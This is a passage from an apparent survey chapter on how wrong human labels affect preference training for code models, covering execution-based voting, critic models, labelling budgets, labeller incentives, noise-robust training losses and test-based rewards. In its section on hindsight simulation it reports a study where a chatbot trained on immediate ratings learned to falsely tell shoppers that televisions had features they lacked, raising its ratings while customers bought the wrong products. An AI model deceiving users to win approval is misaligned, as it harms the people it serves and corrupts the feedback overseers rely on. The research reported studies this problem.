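A labeller who can run a program doesn't have to work out in their head what it does, but they still have to think of something to try. *BigCodeArena* describes a platform that gives ordinary users this option. A user types a request, two unnamed models each write a program, and the platform runs both. It shows the results side by side and at the same moment, so a faster model gains no advantage. The user can click through a web page, play a game or edit the code, then vote for one answer, a tie or "both bad".

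The platform opened in February 2025 with ten models and collected 14,123 conversations in five months. The researchers dropped those with fewer than two rounds or without any executed code, which left 4,731 with usable votes. They turned these into BigCodeReward, a benchmark in which a model predicts the vote. Fifteen models predicted the votes from the code alone, then again with the execution results, such as error messages and screenshots. Thirteen did better with the results, and two did much worse. The table shows five of the fifteen.

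| Model judge | Matches the vote, code only | Matches the vote, with execution results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7% | 62.3% |
| InternVL3-38B | 55.9% | 48.0% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |

The models could choose either answer or a tie, so guessing would match about a third of the votes. Claude Sonnet 4 gained most on requests for diagrams, where its score rose from 55.0% to 71.8%. It is hard to tell from code what a diagram will look like. Claude Sonnet 4 gained only about six points on problem-solving tasks.

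These figures measure how often the judges agree with the voters, and they don't show whether execution makes people's judgements more accurate. The voters had seen the programs running, so a judge that sees the same results is more likely to agree with them, whatever their reasons. If every voter had picked the prettier web page, screenshots would still have raised the judges' scores. To measure the benefit to people, researchers would need two groups to judge the same programs, one with execution and one without, and gold labels to check both. Gong and colleagues came closer to this when they compared experts who only read the code with developers who ran tests.

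Some evidence suggests that the voters were not careless. Two experienced programmers ran all the code in 470 of the conversations, spending up to ten minutes on each, and agreed with the original votes 80.4% and 86.0% of the time. Many of the disagreements arose because both programs worked but handled inputs or error messages differently, and people had tried different things. But the programmers and the voters all judged the programs by using them, so they may have missed the same faults.

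Of 5,557 recorded sessions with a running program, 72% lasted 30 seconds or less, and 5.5% lasted more than two minutes. In half a minute, a user can see that a page is blank or a button does nothing, but probably can't find a calculation that goes wrong on certain inputs. The students in Wen and colleagues' experiment missed such faults even with ten minutes per program.

Running the code also lets people judge how the program looks. In one recorded conversation, a user asked for an event planner and entered a test event to check that the form worked. The user then called the page boring and asked for emojis and brighter colours. The request was reasonable, but a colourful page can make a faulty program look finished, just as neat comments can.

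### Written critiques

A critique can give a labeller information that running the code won't, such as which input to try or a fact about an unfamiliar library. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family that reads a question and an answer, quotes passages from the answer and comments on what is wrong with them.

"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" includes an example from Perry and colleagues' experiment, in which the task was to write a function that opens files only inside the folder `/safedir`. ChatGPT's program checked whether the file's path started with `/safedir`, so it would also open files in a folder called `/safedir_old`. A labeller who tried one file inside the folder and another in a folder with an unrelated name would see the program pass both tests. CriticGPT's critique identified this flaw, but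 it also listed as a fault that the function opens files only for reading, although the task didn't require anything else.

To train such a model, the team needed programs with known faults. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors were also supposed to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the altered program, and the team trained a reward model on the ratings and used it to train CriticGPT with reinforcement learning. CriticGPT is therefore a product of RLHF too, but its labellers knew where the bug was, which labellers usually don't. Contractors agreed much more about which of two critiques was better when they had a description of an inserted bug than when they judged critiques of ordinary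 low-rated code.

For comparison, contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT reviewed programs themselves. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about fifty minutes per program. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline a task, though they declined only 4%. Even so, both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than they did. McAleese and colleagues give three reasons, starting with the most important:

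- Without a model's help, contractors made fewer comments on each program.
- They sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, for example of a particular Python library.
- Some of the bugs were simply very hard to find.

The second reason is a clear case of missing information. The first may have more to do with thoroughness, and it also makes the comparison a little unfair, since the more problems a review lists, the more likely it is to include the right one. The contractors had also designed the inserted bugs to be hard to find. Bugs that labellers had already caught in ChatGPT's ordinary output were less severe on average, and reviewers covered them more completely. The result shows that fifty minutes and a way to run the program are not always enough to find a bug, but it doesn't show that experienced programmers miss most bugs in everyday code.

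In another condition, contractors started from a critique by CriticGPT and edited it. They often kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own. Their reviews missed serious problems much less often than unaided contractors' reviews did, and were about as complete as CriticGPT's own. Other contractors preferred the assisted reviews to the unaided ones in 60.4% of comparisons. However, the assisted reviews contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints than the unaided ones, though fewer than CriticGPT's. Presumably the contractors failed to remove some of the model's false claims.

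The team could adjust this balance. For each program, CriticGPT wrote 28 critiques in stages, and the team picked the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward model score} + \lambda \times \text{number of highlighted passages}$$

A higher $\lambda$ selects longer critiques, which contain more real bugs and more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI don't know which setting would lead to the best labels. To find out, they would have to collect a new dataset for each setting and train a model on it, which they considered too expensive.

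### Whether critiques improve the labels

OpenAI also used CriticGPT to look for errors in a large part of the ChatGPT training answers that one labeller had rated "flawless". Most of these answers had nothing to do with code. Whenever CriticGPT flagged a problem, a contractor re-examined the answer with the help of the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

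This is good evidence that labellers overlook problems they would count against an answer if someone pointed them out. But the two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic flagged. If it had flagged one answer in four, the contractors would have confirmed problems in 6% of all the answers, which is no more than a second person found unaided. People who have just read a complaint may also be more inclined to agree with it. Even so, a critic can help a developer decide which labels to recheck. The team found more real problems and fewer invented ones when they started with the critiques their reward model scored highest.

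A preference label requires a choice between two answers, and McAleese and colleagues ran a smaller experiment to test whether critiques help people make that choice. For difficult competition problems, they paired a solution that passed all the tests with one that failed. Contractors saw a critique of each solution and had 20 minutes to say which was correct, without being able to run the code. The critiques did not significantly help them. The team had to generate a large number of solutions to find pairs that were hard enough, and a single critique from an early version of the critic usually wasn't enough to expose the remaining bugs. Models have improved a lot since then, so a current critic might well do better. Still, given this result, we shouldn't assume that people who write more complete reviews also choose the right answer more often.

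Even an entirely true critique can mislead a labeller comparing two answers. For example, both median functions crash on an empty list. If a critic mentions this only for answer A, the labeller may choose B, which has the same fault and another one. A developer could reduce this risk by asking the critic to check each complaint against both answers.

McAleese and colleagues also warn that critics may introduce new biases that are consistent across labels, which could make RLHF worse. In the earlier voting example, eleven independent labellers who were each wrong 30% of the time produced a wrong majority only 8% of the time. If all eleven instead read the same critique, which is wrong 15% of the time, and always believe it, each labeller makes half as many errors, but the majority is now wrong 15% of the time. The votes are always unanimous, so there is no disagreement to reveal the errors.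 With only one labeller per pair, the critique would still be an improvement, unless its errors favour a particular kind of answer and the policy learns to exploit them. It might be safer to give different labellers critiques from different models, or to have some of them judge without any.

### A few careful labels or many quick ones

Going by the times that Gong and colleagues' experts needed, one tested label costs as much as about four untested ones, and a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between them. For random errors, the earlier formula for flipped labels gives a rough answer. When people are almost evenly divided between two answers, a label with error rate $\eta$ is worth about $(1-2\eta)^2$ as much as a correct one. If $k$ quick labels cost as much as one careful label, and the careful label is always right, the quick ones are the better buy when

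$$k\,(1-2\eta)^2 > 1$$

If there are four quick labels for every careful one, the quick labels are more useful as long as fewer than 25% of them are wrong. At ten to one, the limit is 34%. The calculation doesn't apply to systematic errors. More quick labels would only reinforce those, so even a few careful labels are better.

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied the trade-off by experiment. They trained Llama-3 8B on yes-or-no versions of standard language tasks, first on cheap labels and then on correct ones. A correct label cost $1 in a made-up currency, and a cheap one cost $0.10. For each budget, they looked for the mixture that gave the highest accuracy, averaged over three tasks:

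| Budget | Best accuracy | Cheap labels as a share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

With very little money, it was best to buy only cheap labels, because a few dozen correct ones are too few to train the model well. With a lot of money, cheap labels were a waste. With a budget in between, a mixture worked best. The 90% in the second row somewhat exaggerates the role of cheap labels, because it is a share of the labels rather than of the money. A developer who spends the whole $257 gets about 1,200 cheap labels and 135 correct ones, so slightly more than half the money goes to the correct ones.

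Model size mattered too. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, 256 or 1,024 correct labels did not reliably bring out the knowledge in Llama-3 8B, but they brought out most of the knowledge in the larger Llama-3 70B. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with about the smallest number of examples that OpenAI's training service accepts. Such a model seems to contain most of the answers already and needs only a few examples to learn what the task is. Something similar may apply to code. A strong model may be able to detect that answer B fails on lists of even length, and a few reliable labels might be enough to teach it that this failure matters more than comments. Mallen and Belrose didn't test preference labels, so this is only a conjecture.

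The cheap labels also came from a small language model trained on correct examples, not from hurried people. Its mistakes probably didn't favour one attractive feature the way labellers' mistakes favour tidy code. If they had, the cheap labels would have done more harm, and switching to correct ones would probably have been worthwhile at a lower budget.

A developer who can afford only some careful labels also has to decide which pairs should get them. Mallen and Belrose tried choosing the examples on which the model was least certain after training on cheap labels. With the $257 budget, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, a difference that could be due to chance. The method can miss label errors that the model has already learned to repeat. If a model has learned from hundreds of quick labels to prefer commented code, it will be quite certain about the two median functions, so the method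 won't select them for a second look. Sending a random sample of pairs to careful labellers would catch at least some of these errors.

More time or general experience doesn't always give labellers the information they lack either. OpenAI's contractors spent longer on each program than Gong and colleagues' experts did, and still didn't know certain libraries. A developer could instead send each pair to a labeller who knows the relevant library, but would need a record of what each labeller knows.

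### Feedback after the outcome

Some information becomes available only after the labeller has made the choice. A shopper can tell at once whether a chatbot's advice was clear and friendly, but learns only after the purchase whether the television has the resolution they wanted. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose simulating what happens next before asking for feedback, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

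Their argument compares two ways of estimating what a conversation was worth. Let $z$ be the user's state of mind after it, $s$ the true state of the world (for example, which televisions have which features), and $U(s,z)$ the average value of what the user goes on to do. In slightly simplified notation, the two estimates are

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big] \qquad\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

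Here $b(\cdot\mid z)$ is what the user believes about the world after the conversation, and $P$ is what the simulator assumes about the world. Immediate feedback reflects the first estimate, so a chatbot can earn a better rating by telling the user that a television has a feature it lacks. Lang and colleagues' model has the same weakness. In the second estimate, the false claim can still make the user buy the wrong television, but it doesn't change what the simulator assumes about that television. The claim therefore leads to a bad outcome and a bad rating. The simulator may be wrong about some facts, but as long as it doesn't read the chatbot's claims, the chatbot can't improve its rating by misstating those facts.

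For the main experiment, Liang and colleagues built an artificial shop in which the chatbot knows the features of three products and the customer doesn't. A customer who buys nothing gets a utility of 0, and one who buys an unsuitable product gets −1. If the product is suitable, the utility is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played both the customers and the simulator, and its judgements replaced human labels in training. When the model gave feedback immediately, the chatbot's ratings rose during training while the customers' true utility fell below zero. In one example, a customer wanted an 8K television, but none of the three had that resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two of them did, while the one trained on hindsight feedback said that none did.

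The researchers then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, with 100 people using each. Participants talked to the chatbot, decided whether to buy something and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements, and they could return it. Everyone then rated the service again.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
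| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome, although one regularly led them to buy the wrong thing. This study fits the definition of a label error unusually closely, because the same people judged the same conversation twice and the main change was in what they knew. Collecting a larger number of immediate ratings wouldn't have helped, because for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, these ratings had no significant correlation with true utility.

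The shop is a very favourable case, however, because one fact decides whether a purchase was good, and the researchers could look it up in a table. People who bought nothing received no further information, so they never learned whether the chatbot had wrongly talked them out of a suitable product. The method would be harder to apply to advice about quitting a job, where the consequences depend on many later events. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex situations with several stages would need more elaborate simulations.

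Tests of the method covered shopping, restaurants and choosing courses, but not code. The simplest way to simulate a program's consequences is to run it on the kind of data the user has. Running both median functions on a few hundred realistic lists would quickly reveal B's fault. To reveal a security flaw, the simulation would have to include an attacker who knows about the flaw, and a developer who could build that could also detect the flaw directly.

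### Test questions and bonuses

These aids help only if labellers take the trouble to use them. Two papers by largely the same team treat this as a problem of monitoring and pay. The first, *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), assumes that a labeller judges each pair carefully with probability $\eta$ and otherwise picks an answer at random. (Here $\eta$ measures care, not errors as it did earlier.) The company can't observe $\eta$, so it has to estimate it from a sample of the labels.

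The usual way to check how careful labellers are is to have an expert judge some of the same pairs. This takes many checks, because even two careful people often disagree when the answers are close in quality. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate that, for three of the four preference datasets they examined, the company would have to check between 100 and 500 labels per person to reliably tell a fully careful labeller from a less careful one. If each labeller produces about 1,000 labels a week, experts would have to repeat between a tenth and a half of a week's labelling.

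A cheaper method is to show labellers some pairs twice and see whether they give the same answer. If a careful labeller still changes their mind with probability $\delta/2$, the expected share of matching answers is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta\,(1-\delta)}{2}$$

When $\delta = 0.1$, a fully careful labeller gives the same answer 95% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of the pairs does so 86% of the time. Differences in taste don't affect the comparison, because each labeller is compared only with themselves.

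The test's weakness is its assumption that careless labellers choose at random. A labeller who always picks the longer answer will make the same choice every time, and so will score as perfectly careful on the test. So will a conscientious labeller who misunderstands the median. Repeated pairs can therefore detect random errors, but they miss the systematic errors that do more damage to a reward model.

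The company can then link pay to the test result. It always gains somewhat less this way than if it could observe the labellers' care directly, but the loss shrinks as it checks more labels. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that, with $n$ checked labels, the loss is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$ for an all-or-nothing bonus and to $1/n$ if pay rises steadily with the score. Going from 100 to 400 checked labels cuts the loss to about 44% of its original size with the bonus and to 25% with steadily rising pay.

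Another option is to mix in test questions whose answers the company already knows. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) concludes from a similar model that such questions should have an almost certain answer and look like ordinary items. If the answer is debatable, a careful labeller may fail, and if the question stands out, a careless one will pay attention only for that question. In an experiment with paid participants, questions chosen this way revealed more about the labellers' behaviour than the traditional check, which tells people to give a particular response.

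Questions with an almost certain answer often require only careful reading, so passing them is weak evidence that a labeller can find a bug. With code, a thorough set of tests can establish the answer even when it isn't obvious, so the two median functions would make a good test question. A labeller who prefers B may still be careful, but the company now knows that this person shouldn't judge similar code without help.

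A bonus for judging code correctly would encourage labellers to run it and try more inputs, but this helps only if they can think of inputs that expose the bugs. The students in Wen and colleagues' experiment earned far more for correct verdicts than for wrong ones, yet they still accepted many of the trained model's faulty programs.

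## Training methods that allow for wrong labels

Even well-equipped and well-paid labellers will make some mistakes, so researchers have also changed how models learn from the labels. The standard losses treat a surprising choice as part of the ordinary randomness of the Bradley-Terry model. Alternative losses also assume something about mistakes, for example that every label is equally likely to be wrong or that some labellers are less reliable than others. How well these losses work depends largely on whether the assumption is true.

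### One error rate for all labels

Let $L(y_w,y_l)$ be the standard loss for a label that prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$, whether for a reward model or for DPO, and let $\eta$ again be the share of labels that are wrong. The simplest method, label smoothing, mixes in some of the loss for the opposite label:

$$L_{\text{smooth}} = (1-\eta)\,L(y_w,y_l) + \eta\,L(y_l,y_w)$$

With $\eta$ at 10%, each label counts as 90% of a vote for the chosen answer and 10% of a vote for the rejected one. The loss is lowest when the chosen answer scores 2.20 points higher, so a single mistaken label can't push the scores further apart than that. But smoothing doesn't undo the effect of the mistakes. In the earlier example, flipping a quarter of the labels at random lowered answer A's share from 90% to 70%. Smoothing with $\eta$ at 25% then lowers the fitted share to 60%, further from the original 90%.

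Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, propose a loss that subtracts the second term instead:

$$L_{\text{corr}} = \frac{(1-\eta)\,L(y_w,y_l) - \eta\,L(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\eta}$$

On average, this equals the loss on labels without flips. Suppose the correct label prefers A to B. The dataset contains this label with probability $1-\eta$ and the reverse with probability $\eta$, so the expected loss is

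$$\frac{(1-\eta)\big[(1-\eta)L(A,B)-\eta L(B,A)\big]+\eta\big[(1-\eta)L(B,A)-\eta L(A,B)\big]}{1-2\eta}$$

The two terms with $L(B,A)$ cancel. What remains is $L(A,B)$ multiplied by $\frac{(1-\eta)^2-\eta^2}{1-2\eta}$, which equals 1.

In the earlier example with A two points ahead, the standard loss was 0.13 for a correct label and 2.13 for a wrong one. With $\eta$ at 10%, the corrected losses are −0.12 and 2.38. When 90% of the labels are correct and 10% are wrong, the corrected loss averages 0.13, the same as the standard loss would if every label were correct.

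The correction removes the bias, but it still needs as many extra labels as in the earlier calculation for flipped labels. It also keeps pushing the two scores apart, however large the gap between them. The standard loss pushes with a force of $1-\sigma(\text{gap})$, which fades as the gap in favour of the chosen answer grows. The corrected loss adds a constant force of $\eta/(1-2\eta)$, which at an error rate of 40% is 2, twice the largest force the standard loss can exert. If each pair has only one label, a flexible model can keep lowering the loss by moving the scores further apart, even when the label is wrong. The proofs in *Provably Robust DPO* avoid this by keeping the model's parameters within fixed limits.

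To test the loss, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true rewards, and they kept only pairs whose rewards clearly differed before flipping 40% of the labels. The table shows the average true reward after training with either DPO or a reward model and reinforcement learning.

| Labels and loss | DPO | Reward model |
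|---|---|---|
| No flips, standard loss | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 40% flipped, standard loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 40% flipped, label smoothing | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 40% flipped, corrected loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

This is a favourable test, because the errors were the kind that the loss assumes and the researchers knew the error rate. They also trained Llama-2-7B on the original HH labels, where nobody knows the rate, and had GPT-4 compare its answers with the dataset's chosen answers. The corrected loss improved the starting model's win rate by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for label smoothing. The researchers had tried four values of $\eta$ for the corrected loss and used the best one, 10%, for label smoothing too, which may have put smoothing at a disadvantage. The 10% is the setting that best predicted held-out labels, which probably contain the same mistakes, so it is not an estimate of the error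 rate in HH.

### Rare but serious errors

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, assume instead that most labels are sound and a few are badly wrong. Their method, R3M, gives each pair $i$ its own correction $\delta_i$:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r(y_w)-r(y_l)+\delta_i\big)$$

A large $\delta_i$ explains why a labeller chose an answer with a low score, so the scores don't have to change as much to fit that label. Without a restriction, such corrections could explain every label and the reward model would learn nothing. The loss therefore includes a penalty $\lambda|\delta_i|$, which keeps most corrections at zero. For given scores, the best correction is

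$$\delta_i = \max\big\{0,\ \log(1/\lambda-1) - \big(r(y_w)-r(y_l)\big)\big\}$$

When $\lambda$ is 0.5, the logarithm is zero, so $\delta_i$ is positive only when the current scores contradict the label. With this correction in the loss, the force of any label is at most $\lambda$. A label that contradicts a two-point gap therefore has a force of 0.5 instead of the usual 0.88.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that R3M can learn the rewards about as accurately as it would from clean labels, provided the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset. If a constant share of labels is wrong, such as 10%, this condition fails, and the proven limit on the error doesn't shrink to zero as the developer collects more labels.

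They tested R3M on three simulated robots with three kinds of wrong labels. In the first, errors were more likely on close pairs. In the second, a simulated labeller gave too much weight to the end of each clip, which is a systematic error. In the third, they flipped the labels on the clearest pairs. R3M did better than the standard loss in all but one of the 27 settings, although results often varied more between runs than between methods. When the simulated labeller favoured the end of each clip most strongly, the HalfCheetah robot trained with R3M reached 79% of the performance it achieved with the true reward, compared with 69% with the standard loss.

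Neither method performed well when many labels were grossly wrong. When the team flipped the labels on the clearest 12.5% of HalfCheetah pairs, performance was 87% with R3M and 84% without it. When they flipped 25%, performance fell to 21% with R3M and 9% without it.

The researchers also trained Llama-2 7B on the original labels of two human datasets, HH and TL;DR. Claude 3 Sonnet judged the trained models' answers against those of the model before preference training. R3M won 64.1% of comparisons on HH and 62.1% on TL;DR, while DPO won 59.9% and 57.7%. A simpler method trained a DPO model, dropped the pairs whose labels conflicted with that model's preferences or were only weakly supported by them, and trained again. It won 62.6% on TL;DR, slightly more than R3M, but did worse than plain DPO on HH.

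R3M gave a positive correction to 1.2% of pairs in HH and 10.8% in TL;DR. These shares depend on the penalty, so they are poor estimates of how many labels are wrong. Xu and colleagues' reward models contradicted far more labels, and a larger share in HH than in TL;DR.

### Errors that depend on the answers

To allow for instance-dependent noise, FA-DPO, the method in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimates a separate error probability $\rho(x)$ for each pair. It puts this into the earlier formula for flipped labels in place of a constant error rate. If the model gives the chosen answer a probability $p$ of being the better one, the probability of seeing the recorded label is

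$$\tilde p = (1-\rho(x))\,p + \rho(x)\,(1-p)$$

Training maximises this probability instead of $p$. A small logistic model predicts $\rho(x)$ from the answers' lengths, how predictable their text is to the language model, and the scores the language model implicitly gives them. After a warm-up for this error model, training alternates between it and the language model.

When $\rho(x)$ is 0.5, the label has no effect, and when it is higher, training moves towards the rejected answer. FA-DPO also gives surprising labels less weight than the corrected loss does. With an error rate of 10%, a label that contradicts a two-point gap produces a gradient of 0.43 under FA-DPO and 1.01 under the corrected loss. Both allow for the same errors, but under FA-DPO the contradiction counts as evidence that this particular label may be wrong.

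For the main test, the researchers flipped up to 40% of the labels in UltraFeedback. Another logistic model decided which ones to flip. The table shows how often Pythia-1B, a small language model, ranked pairs correctly according to the original labels:

| Labels flipped | DPO | Label smoothing | Corrected loss | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 67.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 59.0% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
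| 40% | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

At 40%, the corrected loss did worse than plain DPO. It assumes that errors are equally likely on every pair, and its strong, constant correction may also have hurt. FA-DPO's accuracy barely fell, but these errors were unusually easy to learn. The test flipped every pair whose simulated error probability was high enough, and FA-DPO's estimates of that probability had a correlation of 0.95 with the average length of the answers. Real mistakes are unlikely to follow such a simple rule, though the researchers did make the task harder by letting FA-DPO use only length and none of its other features.

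The improvement in the model's own answers was smaller. With 40% of the UltraFeedback labels flipped, answers from the model trained with FA-DPO beat the starting model's answers 70% of the time, compared with 64% for DPO. With no labels flipped, both methods won 67% of the time. HH Golden has much clearer differences between chosen and rejected answers. On that dataset, FA-DPO won 79% of the time at the highest error rate and DPO won 27%, but with the original labels the difference was less than two points. So the evidence that FA-DPO handles simulated errors is much stronger than the evidence that it helps with errors already in a dataset.

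### Errors that depend on the labeller

If several people judge each pair of answers, a developer can try to work out whose labels to trust. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called RGPO. For each labeller, RGPO estimates how often they choose the first answer, the second answer or a tie when each of these is the correct label. Nobody knows the correct labels, so the method starts with a guess, uses it to estimate each labeller's reliability, and then uses those estimates to improve the guess. It repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing much.

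Suppose one labeller is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, and ties don't occur. If the first chooses A and the others choose B, the odds in favour of A are

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{0.4}{0.6}\times\frac{0.4}{0.6} = 4$$

A is therefore correct with a probability of 80%, even though the majority chose B.

RGPO then gives more weight in DPO to pairs on which reliable labellers agree. The difference in weight is fairly small, because even a pair that splits the labellers evenly gets at least half of the maximum weight. Huang and colleagues report that RGPO made the training data more consistent and outperformed standard methods on alignment benchmarks. They designed it for open-ended tasks, which they contrast with code, where there is usually an objectively right answer. RGPO also needs several labels per pair and a record of who gave them, which most public preference datasets lack.

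*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) adds each worker's competence to the Bradley-Terry model and estimates it together with the scores. In models of this kind, less competent people choose more randomly, so their probability of choosing either answer moves towards 50%. But a labeller who can't find a bug may choose the tidy answer 80% of the time, which looks like a clear preference. A single reliability score also can't describe somebody who judges algorithms well but knows little about security.

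The 2024 workshop paper *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes a different adjustment to the Bradley-Terry model, based on how well a labeller's choice is likely to match what they really value, given their knowledge and judgement. In a test where labellers were likely to be unreliable, the resulting preference models gave more weight to qualities such as factual accuracy than models trained with existing methods.

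The two median functions can illustrate the idea, although the following formula is only a simple version of it. As before, a labeller who finds the bug puts A ahead by 8 points, and one who doesn't puts B ahead by 2. If a labeller has a probability $k$ of finding it, then

$$P(A \succ B) = k\,\sigma(8) + (1-k)\,\sigma(-2)$$

When $k$ is 30%, A gets only 38% of the labels. A learner given the value of comments, $k$, and which function had the bug could still infer that working code is worth much more than comments.

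### Correcting the demonstrations instead

Before developers collect preference labels, they usually fine-tune the model on example answers written by people, called demonstrations, which can also be wrong. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, suggest using people's comparisons to correct the demonstrations instead of training the model on the comparisons with DPO.

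Their method splits the demonstrations into two halves and fine-tunes one model on each. Each model then writes new answers to the prompts in the half it hasn't seen, because on its own half it would probably repeat the mistakes it had learned. A labeller compares each new answer with the existing demonstration. Better answers replace the existing ones, up to 15% of the demonstrations per round, starting with the cases in which the labeller is most confident. The developer then trains a new model from scratch on the revised dataset, and the process can start again.

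In simulations, a smaller model supplied both the demonstrations and the comparisons for a larger one. The tasks were school mathematics, safe responses to instructions, and writing SQL queries, which the researchers checked by running them. For SQL, a model with 2 billion parameters supervised one with 70 billion. DPO improved the model little or not at all in any of the four settings, and sometimes made it worse. Correcting the demonstrations consistently helped more. Replacing demonstrations with new answers, without any comparisons, lowered performance.

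Ye and colleagues think DPO failed because it needs a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model when comparisons are unreliable, and that penalty also stops the model from unlearning mistakes it learned from demonstrations. But in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a stronger penalty didn't help against label noise, possibly because those errors were random, while a small model's mistakes are more likely to be systematic.

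The researchers also recruited people to write 1,000 demonstrations for everyday instructions, giving them one or two minutes for each, and to make comparisons in 30 to 60 seconds. One participant, asked to explain a random forest, a machine learning method, described an unmapped forest in nature. Another participant later replaced this with a correct answer from the model. Over two rounds, correcting the demonstrations improved a 70-billion-parameter model faster and more steadily than DPO did, as judged by GPT-4o.

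This study is less informative about label errors, because the participants' comparisons seem to have been fairly reliable. Its results looked most like the simulation with poor demonstrations and accurate comparisons. The study didn't include code, and none of the experiments tested RLHF with a separate reward model. The method depends on labellers choosing the better answer more than half the time, so it wouldn't help with bugs that most of them miss. Choosing the most confident replacements might not help either, since the developers in CodePrefBench were often confident when they overlooked a security flaw.

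### When most labellers are wrong

Tests that use artificial flips may make these methods look better than they are in practice. Researchers add errors to mostly correct labels and measure how well the method recovers the originals, so any mistake already in the dataset counts as correct. Bukharin and colleagues simulated a labeller who overrates the end of a clip, which is closer to a real systematic error, but the true rewards still came from the simulator.

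The earlier median example is harder. There, 70% of labellers miss the bug and most of them choose the commented function B, so B gets 56% of the labels. With many labels for this pair, the methods would give B the following lead over the correct function A:

| Method | Setting | Lead of B in points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard loss | none | 0.24 |
| Label smoothing | $\eta$ = 25% | 0.12 |
| Corrected loss | $\eta$ = 25% | 0.49 |
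| R3M | $\lambda$ = 0.5 | 0.44 |

Label smoothing halves the lead of the wrong function, B, but does not remove it. The corrected loss doubles the lead, because if a quarter of the labels had flipped at random, 56% of labels favouring B would mean that 62% of labellers really preferred it. R3M also increases the lead, because it treats the labels from people who found the bug as outliers.

FA-DPO could in principle reverse the result by estimating that most labels for this pair are wrong. But the labels fit two explanations equally well. Either 62% of labellers prefer B and a quarter of the labels are wrong, or 38% prefer B and three quarters are wrong. The lengths of the two functions don't indicate which one works. Other pairs could help distinguish the two explanations, but only if labellers judged similar bugs correctly in those pairs.

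Estimating the labellers' reliability can increase the influence of wrong labels when most labellers make the same mistakes. Suppose five people judge many pairs of programs. Four of them never test the code and always choose the tidier program, while the fifth tests everything and always chooses the one that works. The tidier program works in 70% of the pairs. RGPO assumes that people make mistakes independently, so it would treat the four labellers' constant agreement as evidence that they are always right, and would estimate that the fifth is wrong 30% of the time.

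To do better, a method needs information that the labels don't contain. Lang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about hidden events, where the learner had to know what the labeller believed. For code, test questions like those described earlier could provide some of this information. They would identify the 30% of labellers who can find bugs like B's, and a model trained on those labellers' labels alone would prefer function A. This doesn't require a gold label for every pair, but it works only for the kinds of bugs that the test questions cover.

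## Tests and model judges in place of human labels

When correct behaviour decides which of two programs is better, a developer can run the programs instead of asking a labeller. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the policy writes several answers to a prompt and a verifier checks each one. For code, the verifier usually runs automated tests and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. If there are no tests, a second language model can judge the answers, as GPT-4 did for the UltraFeedback dataset.

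A common training method called GRPO compares each reward with the others for the same prompt. If the policy writes $G$ answers with rewards $r_1,\ldots,r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If all the answers get the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

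Suppose the policy writes eight median functions. Two work like answer A, four have answer B's bug, and two crash on every list. The advantages depend on which lists the tests include:

| Tests | Like A (correct) | Like B (wrong on most even-length lists) | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3,1,2] | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| [3,1,2] and [1,2,3,4] | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

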